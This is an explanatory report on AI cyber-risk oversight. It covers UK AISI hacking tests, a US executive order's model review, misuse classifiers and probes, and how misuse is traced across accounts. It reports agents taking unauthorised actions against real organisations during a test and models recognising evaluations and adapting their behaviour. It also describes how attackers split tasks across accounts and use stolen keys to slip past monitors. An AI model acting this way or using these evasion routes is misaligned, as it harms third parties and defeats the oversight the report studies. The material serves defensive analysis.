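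These tests can cause harm. UK AISI disclosed that it ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and that in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Staff counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers off. They contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, not counting the time it took to discover. UK AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access.

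### What ten attempts can show

Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can do something. They are far too few to show that it can't.

Suppose a model fails all ten. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with ten failures, a tester can look for the *p* that would produce them 5% of the time:

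(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

A model that succeeds about a quarter of the time could fail all ten attempts by bad luck. After ten failures in ten attempts, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the model's success rate is 26%.

When a model succeeds in some attempts, the same reasoning gives a lower and an upper limit on its true success rate. The table shows these limits for UK AISI's counts, calculated with a standard method, the exact binomial interval.

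| Range | Model | Completed | True rates compatible with the result (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

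The ranges for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap widely. If the versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, the later version would get six or more of the nine by chance about 18% of the time. The improvement is plausible, but these counts are weak evidence for it. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the jump on Zero Energy, from no successes for GPT-5.6 Sol to success in every completed run.

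Small samples can also understate the risk from attackers, who can keep trying. A model with a 5% success rate has a 60% chance of failing all ten tests and looking harmless. An attacker who runs it 100 times against the same kind of target has a better than 99% chance of breaking in at least once, provided nobody notices the failures and blocks further attempts.

A tester would need 299 attempts without a success to bring the upper bound down to 1%. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, this would cost about $50,000, although failed runs might last longer and cost more. Even CAISSI, with its $10 million a year, could afford this for the few models that matter most. But 299 runs on one simulated network reveal little about how the model would do on a different one, so testers also need a variety of networks, which is harder to pay for.

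### When a model passes but is still dangerous

More attempts don't help if the model behaves differently because it has recognised the test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. UK AISI named it the main limitation of its GPT-6 Astra result. In December 2026 OpenAI said its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a news summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*.

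A model that suspects it is being tested might hold back and appear safer than it is. It might also attack more freely because it has worked out that the targets aren't real, in which case UK AISI's 29.2% would be too high. After reviewing the transcripts and earlier incidents, UK AISI concluded only that it was "possible the model could attempt this unsanctioned behaviour" outside a simulation. More realistic simulations and comparisons between test records and records of the model's ordinary use would help, but neither can establish what a model would have done if it had believed the situation was real.

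A result can also go out of date while the model stays the same. A model's performance depends on its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools, stores its notes and controls when it tries again. UK AISI said that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could all improve on the Zero Energy results, so it presents them as a minimum. If a customer builds better scaffolding six months after release, the original test no longer describes the system the customer is running. A developer could retest whenever widely used tools improve, but a single review before release will miss these later gains.

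Hacking tests also provide little evidence about other weapons. DualChem, a chemistry benchmark from Scale AI and CAISSI, has 600 questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. According to FedScoop, Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it, which were generally about 50% accurate, while the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dual-use. Correct answers aren't enough to build a working weapon, so these scores are weaker evidence of danger than a completed network takeover. However, UK AISI has found that models help non-experts succeed at laboratory work they couldn't have done before. The American review discussed below doesn't cover chemistry or biology.

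### Executive Order 14409 clause by clause

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Much of it concerns a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and the defence of government networks. The model review is in section 3 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

Section 3(a) requires a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and others. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that developers may not know in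 advance whether a model meets the threshold, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria as it usually could on a federal standard.

Officials could keep the tasks secret and still publish the general type of test, the number of attempts and the level of success that triggers designation.

Section 3(b) sets out three things that developers can volunteer to do:

- Ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
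- Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- Work with the government to choose those partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may come well before a public release. They are a maximum, so a company could offer two days and still comply with the order. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the review might be too short to identify the risks. For automated tests, 30 days is probably enough, since even GPT-6 Astra's slower runs on Zero Energy typically took under two days and testers can run many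 at once. Reading the records and investigating unexpected results take longer, and the order came with no new money for either.

Under section 3(c), none of this can be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order sets no penalty for developers that don't participate and gives the government no power to stop a release, no matter how bad the test results are. Under section 5, a developer also can't use the order as grounds to sue if it thinks the NSA misjudged its model.

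The review therefore covers every testing step except the last. It includes a harm, tasks, a run and a threshold, but the only role section 3 gives officials once a model crosses the threshold is to help choose who sees it early.

### The framework finalised in August

Officials had 60 days to turn section 3(b) into a working agreement with companies. They finished on 1 August and previewed the framework to selected technology firms, largely leaving out smaller and open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that when the White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final, it did not disclose the framework's text, its metrics or when companies would start using it.

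In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy favours the largest companies, which have seen the rules, over competitors that have not. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose its early access to American models.

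Public information about which models the tests cover comes mainly from reports of a White House meeting with AI companies on 4 August. Officials said at the meeting that open-weight models from Chinese developers would not be tested, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that American open-weight models are also exempt. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also described an exemption. The reports agree, but they concern the same closed meeting and may share sources.

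The exemption probably changes little for Chinese models, because a Chinese company was unlikely to give the NSA an unreleased model voluntarily. American officials can also download and test an open-weight model themselves, though only after release. The exemption matters more for American developers, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so only testing before release could prevent the harm.

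Whether a closed model is covered depends on what counts as state-of-the-art hacking ability. Ramkumar's sources expected the definition to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but perhaps not SpaceX and Meta, and they thought companies and officials might interpret it differently.

### Whether the review is licensing by another name

A licensing system normally requires applicants to ask permission and gives an authority the power to refuse. The text of the order does neither. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the administration has done both in practice. It cites the Commerce Department's action against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, ten days after Trump signed the order, and OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request two weeks later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction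 "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

The centre, a think tank critical of the administration, also worries about who receives early access. In its hypothetical, a president could secretly name one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other's. The order has no public criteria that would rule this out.

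People with different politics reached similar conclusions, including the former White House adviser behind Hyperdimensional. A scholar quoted in the ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) liked the order's voluntary design but warned that it could become a gatekeeping system that favours established firms. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) made the same observation in praise of the order, noting that section 3(c) rules out mandatory approval while the benchmark in section 3(a) is what a mandatory system would need.

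Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, gave the administration's response, saying that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours of its completion and that the framework had to stay flexible. Models quickly solved UK AISI's hardest range, which supports his argument as it applies to fixed tests. His argument is weaker against fixed procedures, such as a deadline for the government's answer or a right of appeal, because they don't depend on what the newest model can do.

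The events of June and July happened before the framework was finished, so they show how officials treat companies but reveal little about the framework's terms. They still affect what "voluntary" means. Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if someone raised safety concerns afterwards. A company that has watched a competitor lose its product for weeks has a strong reason to volunteer. "Licensing in practice" is therefore a fair description only for the three companies most likely to be covered. Those three also get fewer protections than a licence applicant usually would, because a real licensing law would include published criteria and a way to challenge decisions in court.

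### The NSA as standard-setter and judge

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raised the narrower objection that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, and that no outside body with the right expertise can catch an error. If the benchmark had a flaw like the configuration error in Zero Energy, the people best placed to find it would be those who built it.

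The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint independent assessors from its federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

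An extra assessor adds time to a review that lasts at most 30 days, and the federation accepts this delay. The proposal also does more to make assessors independent of companies than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, funds these centres, so an assessor that wants its contract renewed may hesitate to tell the NSA that its threshold is wrong. Still, a second technical team would probably catch honest mistakes, which are likely to be more common than dishonest ones. Letting the assessors report disagreements to Congress would give them recourse if the NSA ignored them.

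NIST's criteria would be the easier reform, because no part of the definition of a trusted partner needs to be secret. For example, a rule could admit any operator of a power grid above a certain size that meets a set security standard. A company left off the list could then show that it qualified.

### Models that nobody submits

UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model, so it can test only those that developers choose to share. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the two companies were preparing in September 2026 to withhold new models from the institute, which would have been Anthropic's second refusal in a month. OpenAI did let the institute test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release that autumn.

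Models that stay inside the company are even harder to cover. Executive Order 14409 lets developers ask about models "under development", but the 30 days of access are tied to the date of a planned release to partners. A model that a company intends to use only for its own research has no such date, even though the Hugging Face attack came from agents in internal use.

The White House Accord, the separate voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September, may bring some outside scrutiny. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal controls in place a month later, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor could ask for a list of every model in internal use and check which ones had been tested, but its power to insist on seeing that list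 will depend on its contract with the company.

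## Screening requests and answers in real time

Once a model is on sale, its developer can check each request as it arrives and each answer as the model writes it. These checks must finish within a few seconds at most, and they have to run on everyone's conversations to find the rare harmful one. The best-documented systems look for requests and answers that involve help with hacking or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

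### One request from prompt to review

Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as for code that exploits a particular software flaw, but this training is imperfect. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in the company's tests with prompts designed to get around a model's rules on hacking, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. Developers therefore add other safeguards so that one failure does limited damage, a strategy the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth.

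A classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories such as allowed and harmful, reads the request before the answer begins. If the request is plainly forbidden, the service refuses it. Otherwise the model starts writing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the service sends the tokens to the user's screen while a detector keeps scoring them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a design in which the service pauses the text if the score is suspicious, while a separate check examines it. If the content is harmful, the service blocks the rest of the answer. If it isn't, the text resumes after a short delay.

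The service also logs the alarm. An account with enough alarms goes to a more thorough automated review and sometimes to a person, who can restrict or ban it. OpenAI can also switch a high-risk account to a stricter setting that makes the model refuse a wider range of requests. Human review can prevent later answers but is too slow to stop one in progress, so software has to do that. Even for its own internal workloads, OpenAI's goal is for an investigator to pick up the most worrying alarms within 30 minutes, according to CPO Magazine.

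### How developers train the detectors

Anthropic trains its text classifiers from a "constitution", a written list of what is allowed and forbidden. A language model writes many artificial conversations of both kinds, and engineers train a smaller model to tell them apart. They then choose the score at which the classifier raises an alarm. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set this threshold so that a classifier would flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot use.

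An activation probe is a small detector that reads a model's internal numerical states instead of its text. A language model computes thousands of these numbers for every token anyway. To train a probe, engineers run labelled conversations through the model they want to protect, save the numbers and fit a weight to each:

score at a token = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of internal numbers, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1.

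Each training label covers a whole conversation, but the probe must score every token as it appears. A conversation that ends with a recipe for nerve gas may begin with ordinary chemistry homework, and simple training on these labels would teach the probe to flag the homework too. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to prevent this. They averaged the raw scores (before σ) over 16 tokens, so that one odd word couldn't trigger an alarm. They also weighted each position in training by the exponential of its averaged score, so a position scoring +3 counts about 3,000 times as much as one scoring −5.

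With this weighting, the harmless opening of a harmful conversation adds almost nothing to the training error, so the probe can learn to treat it as harmless. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation adds a lot to the error, which suits a service where a single alarm can cut off an answer.

Probes need very little extra computation because they reuse numbers the model has already computed. In Cunningham and colleagues' example for Google's open-weight Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small text classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. But a probe works only with the model whose internal numbers it was trained on, while a text classifier can work with any model. OpenAI trains and tunes a separate set of probes for each model, and it introduced them for Sol and Terra, the two larger GPT-5.6 models, but not for the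 smallest, Luna. Anthropic's probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the company's text classifiers did.

### What each design costs

Anthropic's first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for the request and another for the answer. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals, and made the model 23.7% more expensive to run. Cunningham and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, write that these drawbacks limited its practical use.

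The researchers tested three replacements. The first, an exchange classifier, reads the answer together with the request, since some answers make sense only alongside the question. It was more accurate but used 50% more compute. The second adds a classifier about a third of the size, which screens all traffic and passes about 10% to the exchange classifier. The third uses a probe for the initial screening and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. For those exchanges, the system gives nearly equal weight to the probe's score and the text classifier's score.

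| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses testers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

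A serious weakness was an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions about weapons. Anthropic measured the final design's refusals by running it in the background on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025.

The fall in cost is large and convincing, although an updated text classifier alone accounts for a threefold reduction. If the first design in the table costs about as much as the 2025 version, the final one adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model. The improvement in refusals is less impressive than it sounds. The paper compares a rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but it measured 0.073% for the older design, and the probe version refuses slightly more than the two designs before it.

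Testers found too few weaknesses to rank the designs. If the final system were no better than the first, they would still have found one weakness or none about 12% of the time.

OpenAI screens conversations in two stages. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and if it does, a slower "safety reasoner" determines whether the content breaks the rules. Recognising a topic is easier than recognising harm, so the classifier should miss little. But because it selects conversations by topic alone, the safety reasoner also has to examine many legitimate ones from scientists and security staff.

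Google DeepMind's version concentrates on hacking requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained on labelled requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash and paired with a language model prompted to classify the same requests. The system uses the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low, and runs the language model only when the score falls in between. One such pairing made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. Most users do not have to wait for the language model. However, the system does not catch the probe's errors when the score is very high or very low, whereas Anthropic's design runs a second check before it blocks anything.

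A few harmful lines in a long prompt are hard to detect because they barely change an average taken over a million tokens. Training directly on long prompts took 22 times as much compute. Kramár and colleagues instead had their preferred probe score stretches of ten tokens and keep the highest score. The study covered only requests, not answers. Google has since used its findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

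OpenAI also watches for unauthorised actions whenever Astra uses tools, and this monitoring still carries a "significant compute cost", according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

### One hundred harmful exchanges in 100 million

The hypothetical service described earlier handles 100 million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful. If its detector catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it raises 95 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 1,050 is real. If a reviewer needs five minutes per alarm, reviewing a day's alarms would take more than 1,000 eight-hour shifts.

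Now suppose a slower check examines every alarm and keeps 90% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones:

- True alarms: 95 × 0.90 ≈ 86
- False alarms: 100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000

Eleven or 12 reviewers could handle the remaining alarms, about 8% of which are real. However, the service now misses about 14 harmful exchanges a day instead of 5. The slower check wrongly dismissed about nine of those 14, so a better one could catch them, but it could not catch the other five because the first detector never passed them on. This is why developers set the first detector to be oversensitive. At Anthropic's published rates, this service would send 5.5 million exchanges a day to the text classifier.

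It would also refuse about 50,000 exchanges. That is too many for people to review, but users can tolerate a refusal in one exchange out of 2,000. A developer can therefore let software block exchanges on fairly weak evidence and save its reviewers for accounts that repeatedly trigger alarms.

The 8% figure assumes that the slower check wrongly flags 1% of the harmless exchanges that the faster detector has already flagged. Those exchanges are the ones that look harmful, so tests on ordinary conversations would greatly underestimate this rate. When Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier, it wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary prompts but 14.09% of harmless questions about security. If all 100,000 false alarms were questions of that sort and the slower check had the same error rate on them, about 14,000 would remain, and only about 0.6% of the remaining alarms would be real.

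Detectors also tend to miss the same cases. OpenAI tested its GPT-5.6 monitors on difficult examples and reported how many they caught from the request, from the answer and overall. The overall figures are higher than those for either check alone, so they presumably count a case as caught if either check caught it.

| Subject | Caught from the request | Caught from the answer | Caught overall | Overall if misses were independent |
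|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

For cybersecurity, checking the request as well as the answer added less than one percentage point. Both checks apply the same rules, and an ambiguous request often leads to an ambiguous answer. OpenAI chose hard examples, so ordinary misuse may be easier to catch. Determined attackers may still get through, since UK AISI found gaps in the cyber safeguards in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI gives no false-positive rate with these figures, so readers cannot tell how many legitimate users the monitors interrupt.

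The best remedy is to combine detectors that make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a text classifier agreed less about which exchanges were suspicious than two text classifiers did. Combining the probe with one text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers, and used less compute. For the same reason, OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers that back them up.

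### Why hacking requests are harder to judge

Few people have a good reason to ask how to make a toxin more potent, and most of those who do work for institutions that can vouch for them. Many people, however, look for software flaws for a living, and they often write the same code an attacker would to prove that a flaw is real and that a repair works. Unlike attackers, they have permission to test the system, but a prompt contains no proof of that permission, so even a better classifier can't determine from the prompt whether a user has it.

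Kramár and colleagues had security experts write and label harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax happened. Their preferred probe flagged 6.71% of these questions and missed 8.58% of short requests for help with an attack. To set the alarm threshold, they weighted the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts 25 times as heavily as the rate on security questions. That is reasonable for a product with mostly ordinary users, but it puts much of the inconvenience of false alarms on people who repair software.

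The difference between ordinary and dangerous help also changes over time. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out that a lasting threshold for extreme risk is hard to set because new flaws keep appearing while old ones get patched. A classifier trained on last year's definition of an advanced attack may block what has since become routine.

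OpenAI chose to risk blocking too much rather than too little. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards stop roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those of earlier models, but the figure doesn't show how much of that activity was an attack. OpenAI concedes that the safeguards will inconvenience harmless users and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model, which is a sensible way to make a wrongful refusal less disruptive. It also warns that Astra's safety checks may interrupt long-running tasks and work with no obvious link to security.

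OpenAI expects a serious cyberattack to take dozens or hundreds of exchanges, so a monitor that misses one step may catch another. These extra chances help less if the monitor keeps making the same mistake or if the attacker divides the work among several accounts.

### Access for verified defenders

A prompt can't show whether the user has permission, so developers have started to ask for evidence about the user. The public version of Astra helps with defensive tasks such as secure code review but blocks the creation of exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Individuals who verify their identity and organisations that apply for their teams can get wider access through OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme. It permits work such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real, in systems that the user is authorised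 to test. OpenAI still monitors these users and refuses the most dangerous requests.

In August 2026 OpenAI expanded Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders, and split it in two, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*. Daybreak Blue offers general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red gives approved organisations access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse fewer risky requests.

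In OpenAI's internal test of advanced hacking requests, as reported by the software vendor Waxell, Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with the system-level cyber filters off, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. A separate model was necessary because nearly all of Sol's refusals on this test came from its training, so switching off filters for a trusted customer would hardly have helped. Filters probably matter more against people who have found a way to get around the model's trained refusals.

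Verified access also lets the developer make the public filter strict without refusing as many legitimate requests, if most professional defenders use a separate service. When a verified user triggers an alarm, the developer knows who that person is and can call them.

But verifying a user's identity reveals little about their intentions, and it doesn't prove that they have permission to test a particular system. Attackers also have reason to steal verified accounts, which is presumably why OpenAI requires individual members to turn on stronger account security to keep access to its most capable cyber models. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may struggle to qualify or may live in a country that OpenAI considers high-risk. Access can also come late. For example, OpenAI planned to offer Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers before the rest of Daybreak Blue.

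Anthropic and Google also put their most cyber-capable configurations behind separate access tiers, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. The companies don't share a standard. In August, Anthropic eased some restrictions on its Fable model while OpenAI was tightening controls on Astra, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Tightens Security Measures for Astra Model* (2026). A defender or an attacker whom one company turns away may therefore get help from another.

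### Privacy, deleted records and other companies' clouds

Screening everyone means software reads every conversation, including those about illnesses, lawsuits and unreleased products. How intrusive this is depends largely on what the developer keeps and who can open it. A service can compute a probe's score and discard it immediately. A full log lets a reviewer correct a wrongful block, but it also lets the reviewer read the conversation. In the base-rate example, the lightweight detector alone would send reviewers about 100,000 innocent conversations a day. The slower check takes more computing, but it would cut that number to 1,000, which protects privacy as well as saving labour.

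Developers also use real conversations to build the detectors. Google DeepMind trained its probes partly on user traffic with personal details removed, and OpenAI based some of the difficult cases for its monitors on production traffic. Artificial conversations would protect privacy better, but they may resemble real use less closely, which would make the measured false-positive rate less reliable.

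Some business customers want zero data retention, an arrangement in which the developer doesn't store prompts and answers after the model has replied. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to company documents, lists an OpenAI post titled "Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models". Real-time blocking can still work under this arrangement, because the detectors need the text only while the model is processing it. However, human reviewers have no stored text to read, and neither do investigators if a victim reports an attack three weeks later. The developer also loses the examples it would use to correct the detectors' mistakes.

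If a customer wants its records deleted, the developer could compromise by keeping each exchange's screening score, time and account number but not its text. The developer could then see that an account had triggered 50 alarms in a week, but not whether they were false. Alternatively, with the customer's agreement, it could store only flagged exchanges, and only for a short time. A spy agency has at least as much reason as a hospital to want its records deleted, so a developer should know who a customer is before agreeing to delete its records.

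When a developer offers its model through another company's cloud, a text classifier can run wherever someone can read the conversation, but a probe has to run alongside the model on the cloud company's machines. The developer can supply both detectors with the model, but whether it learns of their alarms depends on its contract with the cloud company. If it doesn't, it can't tell whether the detectors work there.

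Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) notes that classifiers and user monitoring may also be relevant to businesses that build their own products on a model. But a small company selling a tutoring app is unlikely to have anyone who can investigate an alarm about nerve agents. Without further information, the model's developer sees all of the app's users as one customer and may have to choose between cutting off every student and letting one dangerous user continue. OpenAI lets such businesses attach an identifier to each user's traffic so that it can restrict that user alone. The identifier is optional, and requiring it for access to the most dangerous capabilities would solve much of this problem without giving OpenAI anyone's name.

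## Tracing hostile users across accounts

A spy who wants to steal data from a company's network might ask a model to list the services on a server, then to check whether a password still works, then to write a script that copies a database. Network administrators routinely make all three requests. Someone can recognize the spy's plan only by looking at the requests together, and the spy may have sent them from different accounts.

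Some harm is not visible in the conversations themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based app studio that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, these personas chatted with at least 25,000 users, who believed the service was fully human. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of any role-play product, and the conversations gave no sign of how the studio deceived and charged its customers, so investigators had to examine the studio's business as well.

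### A job in fifty parts

Suppose an attacker divides a job into 50 parts, and a detector has a 2% chance of flagging each one. If the flags are independent, the chance of at least one flag is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

If a hostile user splits a task across 50 accounts that nobody has connected, monitoring will probably produce one flag on one account. Honest users often set off flags like that, and a reviewer who opens the account will find a single, slightly odd question.

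If investigators can link the accounts, they can wait for a second flag before acting. The table compares the attacker with a group of 50 harmless exchanges, assuming a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| What the investigator sees | Attacker's 50 parts | 50 harmless exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| A flag on one given exchange | 2% | 0.1% |
| At least one flag among the 50 | 64% | 4.9% |
| At least two flags among the 50 | 26% | 0.12% |

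An investigator who requires two flags catches about a quarter of these jobs and bothers roughly one harmless group in 840. If the accounts aren't linked, none of them can reach two flags in this example.

Assuming independence overstates the chance of detection, because an attacker who finds a wording that gets one part through will probably reuse it for the others. In the extreme case, where the detector flags either every part or none, the chance of catching anything falls back to 2%.

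### How investigators connect accounts

Investigators link accounts by finding details they share. The examples below come from Anthropic's 2026 cases. Each kind of shared detail also has an innocent explanation.

| Clue | Example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment and identity | Thousands of accounts with throwaway email addresses and virtual payment cards | Customers who value their privacy use both |
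| Network address | Logins through proxies (relay machines) shared with a banned account farm | Strangers often share a proxy |
| Timing | About 70 supposedly independent news sites whose domains all date from the same ten weeks | An agency may build sites for many clients at once |
| Shared tools and text | The same instruction files, nearly word for word, in hundreds of sessions | People download the same public software |
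| Repeated targets | The same kind of attack on about thirty AI companies in four days | A security firm may test many clients |

One shared detail is therefore weak evidence, but several together are much stronger. The 70 news sites also shared a hosting setup, which let investigators trace them to one Claude account and then to a French advertising agency.

Several people can also share one account. One account that Anthropic investigated belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer used Claude to draft a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. To assess that customer, an investigator first has to separate their messages from everyone else's.

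Stolen API keys cause a similar problem. An API key is a code that lets software use a paid account, and whoever holds it looks like the owner. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties and media using only stolen keys, mixing the requests with the owners' normal traffic. Payment data would have led investigators to the victims. A simple ban would also have cut off the victims' own software.

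Long campaigns produce more text than anyone can read. Anthropic said in 2025 that its investigators used two research tools to handle this volume, Clio and hierarchical summarisation. In hierarchical summarisation, a model summarises each conversation and then summarises the summaries. An investigator can then notice, for example, that an account has kept returning to the same ministry's mail server for three weeks. The method can also lose details the investigator needs, because summaries are likely to leave out steps that look unimportant on their own.

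### From a flag to a name

A detector can flag activity in a second, but attribution, or working out who is behind it, can take people days or weeks. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the team's work as detecting, investigating, attributing (only where the evidence allows) and disrupting.

A case from May 2026 shows what the human work adds. Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application, along with every related exchange. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and evade immunity. An automatic system would have recorded the case as a success and not investigated further.

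Reviewers noticed that the applicants appeared to be civilians but would do the work at a military research institute. They investigated further and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to several companies' models from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm. But a government would want to know about the platform, and scoring each exchange separately could not have revealed it.

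Outsiders sometimes supply the first clue. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project. Most of the text looked like a local journalist's work. OpenAI learned about a Russian front organisation in Latin America from internal reports its operators had written with ChatGPT, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. Much of the published research was apparently original work by local employees who didn't know whom they worked for (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*), so a search for AI-written articles might have missed the operation.

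Attribution is getting harder as models improve. A difficult break-in used to suggest a well-funded state service, but Anthropic now considers skill an unreliable guide to who is responsible. Two members of one espionage group it investigated were undergraduates at a university in Hunan. A company can ban hostile users without knowing whether they work for a government, but a foreign ministry needs to know before it can decide how to respond.

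### GTG-1002

In the best-known case of this kind, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool, in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it labels GTG-1002. The group's software held the overall plan and gave Claude small technical tasks, such as scanning a system or testing a password, that each looked legitimate in isolation. Anthropic eventually detected the attack because it was sustained.

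Anthropic then investigated for ten days. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. It told the public on 13 November, about two months after the first detection.

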